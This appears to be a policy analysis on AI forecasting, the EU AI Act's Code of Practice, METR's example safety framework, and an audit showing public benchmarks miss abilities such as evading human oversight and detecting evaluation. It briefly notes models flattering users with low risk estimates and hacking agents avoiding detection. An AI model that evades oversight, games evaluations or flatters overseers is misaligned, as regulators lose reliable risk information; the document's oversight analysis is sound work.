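Overseers are particularly interested in forecasts about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten claims that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and some predictions about AI forecasting fit this pattern. In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, as Bastani and colleagues reported that October. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026, Silver's estimate looked far too slow and Cowen's about right. The institute's expert panel had given dates of 2028 to 2033, which also look slow, although they were for beating the superforecasters and not just matching them. One superforecaster on the panel had expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard for AI", as Good Judgment reports.

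Some forecasts have been too fast. The institute's projection for market questions, for example, was about three months early. Astral Codex Ten cites a long list of underestimates collected by the writer Ben Todd, but a list of failures can't show how often forecasts fail. To measure that, someone would have to record a set of forecasts in advance and count the errors in both directions.

Astral Codex Ten's own example is also unsettled. It says that in the summer of 2026, forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven mathematical problems. The example probably refers to the Navier–Stokes problem, on which OpenAI claimed a result in September 2026. But the institute can't confirm a solution before late 2028, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years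 and general acceptance by mathematicians. Whether the 5% forecast failed may also depend on how the question defined "solve". Even an accepted proof would not show that 5% was a bad estimate, since events with that chance happen one time in 20.

### Why forecasts about AI may be too slow

Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations. The first is that forecasters made one large mistake that affected many questions. Most measures of AI ability rise together, so anyone who underestimated the general pace would be wrong about nearly all of them. Twenty forecasts that each have an even chance of being too slow will all be too slow about one time in a million if they are independent, but half the time if they all depend on the same pace. On this view, the errors give little reason to distrust the next forecast.

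The other explanation is that the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for current circumstances. People who reasoned from a big idea, such as scaling laws (the observed patterns in how models improve with more data and computing power), may have done better.

The usual method could keep producing forecasts that are too low, even if the forecaster learns from every result. Suppose an ability doubles every year, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80. A forecaster who expects each year's gain to equal the last will predict 30 instead of 40, and then 60 instead of 80.

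The pattern over time gives some evidence for the second explanation. If forecasters corrected their view of the pace after each year, they should sometimes overestimate progress. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely each year, forecasters would underestimate progress five years in a row only about 3% of the time. However, this assumes that forecasters did correct their view each year and that "every year" is an accurate summary of the record.

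Forecasting from growth curves instead of base rates can also fail. In the experiments by Merrill and colleagues, the more capable models did worse because they projected that exponential growth would continue, and it stopped. AI progress might also slow if, for example, developers run short of money or electricity. A forecaster who has learned only to raise every estimate will do well until progress slows and then do badly.

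Prompting doesn't seem to solve the problem. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's experts what happens when an AI forecaster is told to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress. They said the system just raises its estimates on every AI question, without working out what else would follow. It could be asked which policies would help if superintelligence arrived by 2030, but the usefulness of its answer would depend on its skill at conditional questions, which is also in doubt.

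Repeated forecasts could separate the two explanations. Each year, forecasters could give ranges for the same measures of AI progress, such as the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. If they made one shared mistake and have since corrected it, later results should fall on both sides of their central estimates. Results that are repeatedly above those estimates would suggest the method is wrong.

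## How developers and regulators use these tests, and what the gaps cost

A test result affects risk only when someone acts on it, so developers and regulators try to decide in advance how to respond. They name an ability that could cause serious harm, choose a test for it, set a threshold, and say what they will do if a model crosses that threshold.

### From an ability to an action

METR, a nonprofit organization that tests AI models, has written a specimen plan of this kind for an imaginary developer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes these steps for cyberattacks:

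| Step | METR's example |
|---|---|
| Ability | Carrying out damaging cyberattacks without human help, at no more than the cost of human experts |
| Test | Hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours |
| Threshold | The model solves them with 50% reliability |
| Action before developing such a model | Security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it |
| Action before releasing it | Identity checks on customers who want its advanced hacking abilities |

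METR does not recommend these particular rules and doubts that they would reduce the risks to an acceptable level. But each step is specific enough for someone else to check. The rules need a threshold so that a developer can't call any score acceptable, and a test to show whether the model has crossed it.

The developer also has to decide when to test. METR's example calls for quick evaluations whenever the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each round of post-training, and before the model gets new tools. A new ability shown on a benchmark is another trigger, so the choice of benchmarks helps determine when a model is examined more closely.

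The August 2025 version of the example lists the abilities a developer would consider when deciding which extra risks to analyze. These include persuasion, autonomy, self-awareness and AI research, but not forecasting or planning. One could write similar steps for forecasting, so that a large enough gain leads to direct tests for dangerous abilities.

A forecasting threshold would be harder to justify than the one for cyberattacks. A model that can do eight hours of expert hacking is obviously dangerous, but nobody has shown what Brier score would make a model dangerous. A forecasting score is therefore better used as a reason to test further than as a limit on release.

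### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta said it would not sign, according to Georgetown University's CSET (2025), but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety work aligns with the Code.

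Appendix 1 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists 14 model capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk. One is "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". Another is self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to detect whether it is being evaluated.

Forecasting is also part of the developer's own work under the Code:

- Measure 3.1 suggests forecasting general trends, such as the growth of computing power, as one way to gather information about a risk.
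- Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of each harm.
- Measure 1.1 requires an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

Developers use the list to identify risks and then run evaluations that suit those risks, so they don't have to test every ability on it. They must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code's description of loss of control mentions self-reasoning, but none of the four descriptions mentions forecasting, so a developer could probably comply without giving its model any forecasting questions.

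The list also treats planning, forecasting and strategizing as one item. A model might predict interest rates well and still be bad at organizing a long project, so a good test of one ability would not cover the others.

Some of the tests in earlier sections would fit the Code's timetable. The Code requires lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the developer defines by time, computing power, number of users or similar measures. Questions with known probabilities and consistency checks would suit these evaluations because they give results within hours. Live forecasting takes weeks, which is too slow, but its results could go into the fuller report on a company's most capable models, which the company must normally update at least every six months.

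The Code also says that assessments should consider, as far as is foreseeable, the software that people may build a model into. For forecasting, this would mean testing the model in a strong scaffold, because a test with one simple prompt would underestimate what the company's customers could do with the model.

### Who sets the thresholds

Under the Code, developers define their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. CSET considers it critical that companies define the tiers in advance, so that they can't decide just before a release to tolerate more risk.

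This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can later revise its framework if it records how and why. Some frameworks may also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a developer considers proceeding because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July meeting at which the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, told the signatories that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed safeguards.

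Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that access to documents is not enough. Developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

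Forecasting scores show why this would help. Two companies might report the same Brier score even though one showed its model the market price and the other did not. They might also have used different scaffolds, or dropped different questions as unfair. A regulator who saw only the scores would think the models were equally good.

The AI Office could avoid the problem by giving every leading model the same questions in the same scaffold, but it would need the staff to do so. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the office to study the latest AI developments and work out what they meant for its work. Judging a company's forecasts takes the same skill. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reprints with the Code, the experts recommended creating a foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit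 to 100 people. The office may have changed since 2025.

### An audit of six benchmarks

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how well public benchmarks cover the abilities and tendencies listed in the Code. They looked at which benchmarks five large developers reported and chose five of those, then added Humanity's Last Exam as an example of a newer test. Experts labeled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers compared three language models with the experts, picked the one that agreed with them best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had it label all 194,955 questions:

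| What the question tests | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Planning, forecasting or strategizing | 851 | 3.0% |
| Self-reasoning | 11 | 0.2% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| AI research and development | 0 | 0% |

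The last three abilities are central to the risk of losing control of an AI system. The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can test several things.

Detailed counts from Prandi and colleagues show that their percentages are shares of all questions, although the researchers describe them as shares of the questions relevant to the Code. For example, all 11 questions on self-reasoning are in TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. They make up 1.4% of that set and none of the other five, so the average across the six sets is 0.23%.

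The figure of 851 overstates how much the benchmarks test forecasting. The audit defines that category as complex multi-step reasoning and strategic thinking, and does not include forecasting. Two thirds of the questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for earlier models, and a quarter come from Humanity's Last Exam. All six benchmarks have fixed answers, so none tests predictions of future events.

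The labels for the rarer categories are also uncertain. At the rates in Gemini's labels, the experts' sample would have contained only five or six questions on planning and probably none on self-reasoning, so good agreement over the whole sample is weak evidence that the labels for those categories are right. Gemini also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, which is hard to believe of an academic exam.

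The total is also inflated, because the audit counts 115,700 questions for MMLU, a general knowledge exam with only about 14,000 test questions. The audit's figure appears to include the training questions distributed with the exam. This affects the raw totals more than the averages, in which each benchmark counts equally.

The choice of benchmarks matters most when interpreting the audit. It includes no forecasting benchmarks or coding tests, although coding is a large part of AI research. It also leaves out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using, so its count of only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers excludes that test's questions. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also arrange specialized tests that are often confidential. Their audit is good evidence that a company can't demonstrate safety with familiar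 public benchmarks alone, but it isn't evidence that nobody tests for the missing abilities.

Because the audit sorts questions and not scoring methods, it can miss tests of self-knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam requires models to state their confidence in every answer, yet the audit finds no self-reasoning in it. The audit also counts most of MMLU as a test of hallucination, because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. The researchers say this conflates a lack of knowledge with the more dangerous tendency to make things up. A company could cite tens of thousands of such questions as hallucination tests without having checked whether its model can identify its own guesses.

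### When a change in strategic ability goes unnoticed

Suppose a new model scores about the same as its predecessor on familiar benchmarks but is much better at judging which of its plans will work. A developer that relies on those benchmarks would see no reason to look closer. Even if the developer also tests at fixed intervals, it would miss the change unless one of the tests depends on this kind of judgment.

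One could argue that developers should concentrate on direct tests of hacking, biological weapons and AI research, because these measure something close to the harm itself. An eight-hour hacking challenge already requires planning, so if better judgment makes a model a more effective hacker, its score should rise. A better forecasting score is more ambiguous, since the same improvement could help a health ministry prepare for an epidemic. A developer that could run only one kind of test should choose the direct one.

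However, a direct test that lets the model fail without consequences can miss better judgment. In the earlier example, one hacking agent's actions work 20% of the time and the other's work 80% of the time. If each agent has to complete five steps to break into a network and the test lets them keep trying, both will eventually finish and get full marks.

In a real attack, the defenders might notice. If each failed action has a 10% chance of giving the agent away, the chance that an agent whose actions work with probability p completes all five steps undetected is

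(p ÷ (1 − 0.9(1 − p)))⁵

This is 19% for the first agent and 88% for the second. The test would have rated them as equal.

The best remedy is probably to improve the direct test. Testers could count failed actions as well as completed tasks, and have the agent estimate its chance of success before each attempt. This would show how accurately the agent predicts its own success in the setting where that matters. It would also cost less than separate forecasting tests, and the results would be easier to use in decisions about release.

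Direct tests cover only the harms someone has thought of and can stage in a laboratory. The Code also lists threats to economic security and concentrated power among the risks developers should consider. A company or government with much better foresight than its rivals might gain power through trading and negotiation, without hacking anything. It's hard to design an eight-hour challenge that tests for this, but a forecasting test against strong opponents would come closer.

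### When people trust an unreliable estimate

The Code lets a developer estimate a risk with a percentage range for its probability and a range in euros for the damage, or describe the risk as "moderate" or its probability as "unlikely". Nobody can score the verbal estimates against what happens, because one reader might take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%.

A developer or regulator might ask an AI system for a probability, since the best systems now roughly match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But that record comes mostly from questions that resolve within months, and a forecaster can misjudge the probability of rare disasters by a factor of ten with almost no effect on its score.

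Such a mistake could be expensive. Suppose a disaster would cause €10 billion in damage and has a 1% chance of happening this year, but an AI system puts the chance at 0.1%. A safeguard that halves the risk costs €40 million:

| | Estimated chance of 0.1% | True chance of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | €10 million | €100 million |
| Benefit of halving the risk | €5 million | €50 million |
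| Is the safeguard worth €40 million? | No | Yes |

The decision would be wrong, and the year would probably pass without a disaster, which would seem to confirm it.

A company that asks its own model about the risks of its products may also get a biased answer, because models tend to agree with their users and the company would like to hear that the risk is low.

The Code contains a partial safeguard. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Suppose a company's threshold is a 50% success rate on hacking tasks, and its earlier models have typically scored 15 percentage points higher in outside testing than in the company's own. The company should act once its own tests show a 35% success rate.

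To apply this rule to an AI system's risk estimates, a developer would need a record of how well the system has answered similar questions, which are questions about rare events and events that depend on a decision. Very little of that record exists. Until it does, a developer has no good basis for choosing a small margin, even if the system predicts elections or oil prices well.

### When nobody can check a timeline

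A developer that learns late that its model is nearing the next risk tier may not have time to prepare. In METR's example, the developer must strengthen its security before it develops a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Suppose the work takes 12 months and the developer expects to need it in 18. If the model is ready in eight months, the developer must either halt development for four months or go ahead with a model that thieves could steal too easily.

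The Code lets a company give a range of dates with no probability attached. A range such as "one to five years" is hard to fault and gives little help with planning. A probability distribution is more useful, and one can score it. Suppose a company makes these predictions and reaches the next tier after nine months:

| Deadline | Chance of reaching the tier by then | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
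| 6 months | 10% | Not reached | 0.01 |
| 12 months | 40% | Reached | 0.36 |
| 24 months | 80% | Reached | 0.04 |

The average is 0.14, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% each time. A single result is weak evidence of the company's skill, but a regulator could collect more. The experts who drafted the Code expected the rules on systemic risk to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If ten companies each made one estimate for each of the four main risks, the regulator would have 40 results.

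Those results would not be independent, because the same technical advance could bring several companies to a new tier at once. If the ten companies' errors had a correlation of 0.5 for each risk, the 40 results would contain about as much information as seven independent ones. Overseers would need years of results to judge whether the companies were well calibrated, but they could detect a large error sooner, such as companies reaching nearly every tier before their central dates.

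The measures on timelines do not require developers to score their old estimates. The AI Office could score them, since it receives each unredacted framework within five business days of approval. Outsiders mostly could not, because companies only have to publish a summary without sensitive commercial information, and only where this is necessary for dealing with systemic risks. CSET criticizes this arrangement for limiting public scrutiny.

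The company also has a conflict of interest, because it makes the forecast, influences when its model will be ready, defines the tier and normally decides whether the model has reached it. A company that reached a tier earlier than predicted could avoid embarrassment by calling the test inconclusive. The forecast would be easier to trust if the company named the exact test in advance and an outside evaluator ran it.

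### Combining companies' forecasts

The Code allows developers to draw on forecasts and surveys they produce together. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. CADE's account of the next meeting, on 17 July 2026, mentions no further progress on this.

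Averaging the companies' forecasts reduces errors that differ from one company to another, and a published average could inform the public without revealing any one company's plans. Averaging would not remove errors that the companies share, so if all of them underestimate the general pace of AI progress, the average will be too low.

The taskforce would also need the companies to forecast a common milestone, such as a 50% success rate on one agreed set of tasks. Each company defines its own tiers, so one company's "next tier" for hacking might mean tasks that take an expert eight hours, while another's might mean tasks that take 40 hours. Averaging the two companies' forecast dates would not give an estimate of when any particular event will happen.

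Even with a common milestone, the average could mislead. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of reaching a dangerous tier within a year. The average is 20%, but the public is at risk as soon as one company gets there. If the companies' chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If all five companies depend on the same breakthrough, the probability that any of them reaches the milestone could be as low as 20%. The AI Office can't tell from the five separate estimates which figure is closer to the truth. It would also have to ask each company how likely it is that any company will reach the milestone by that date.
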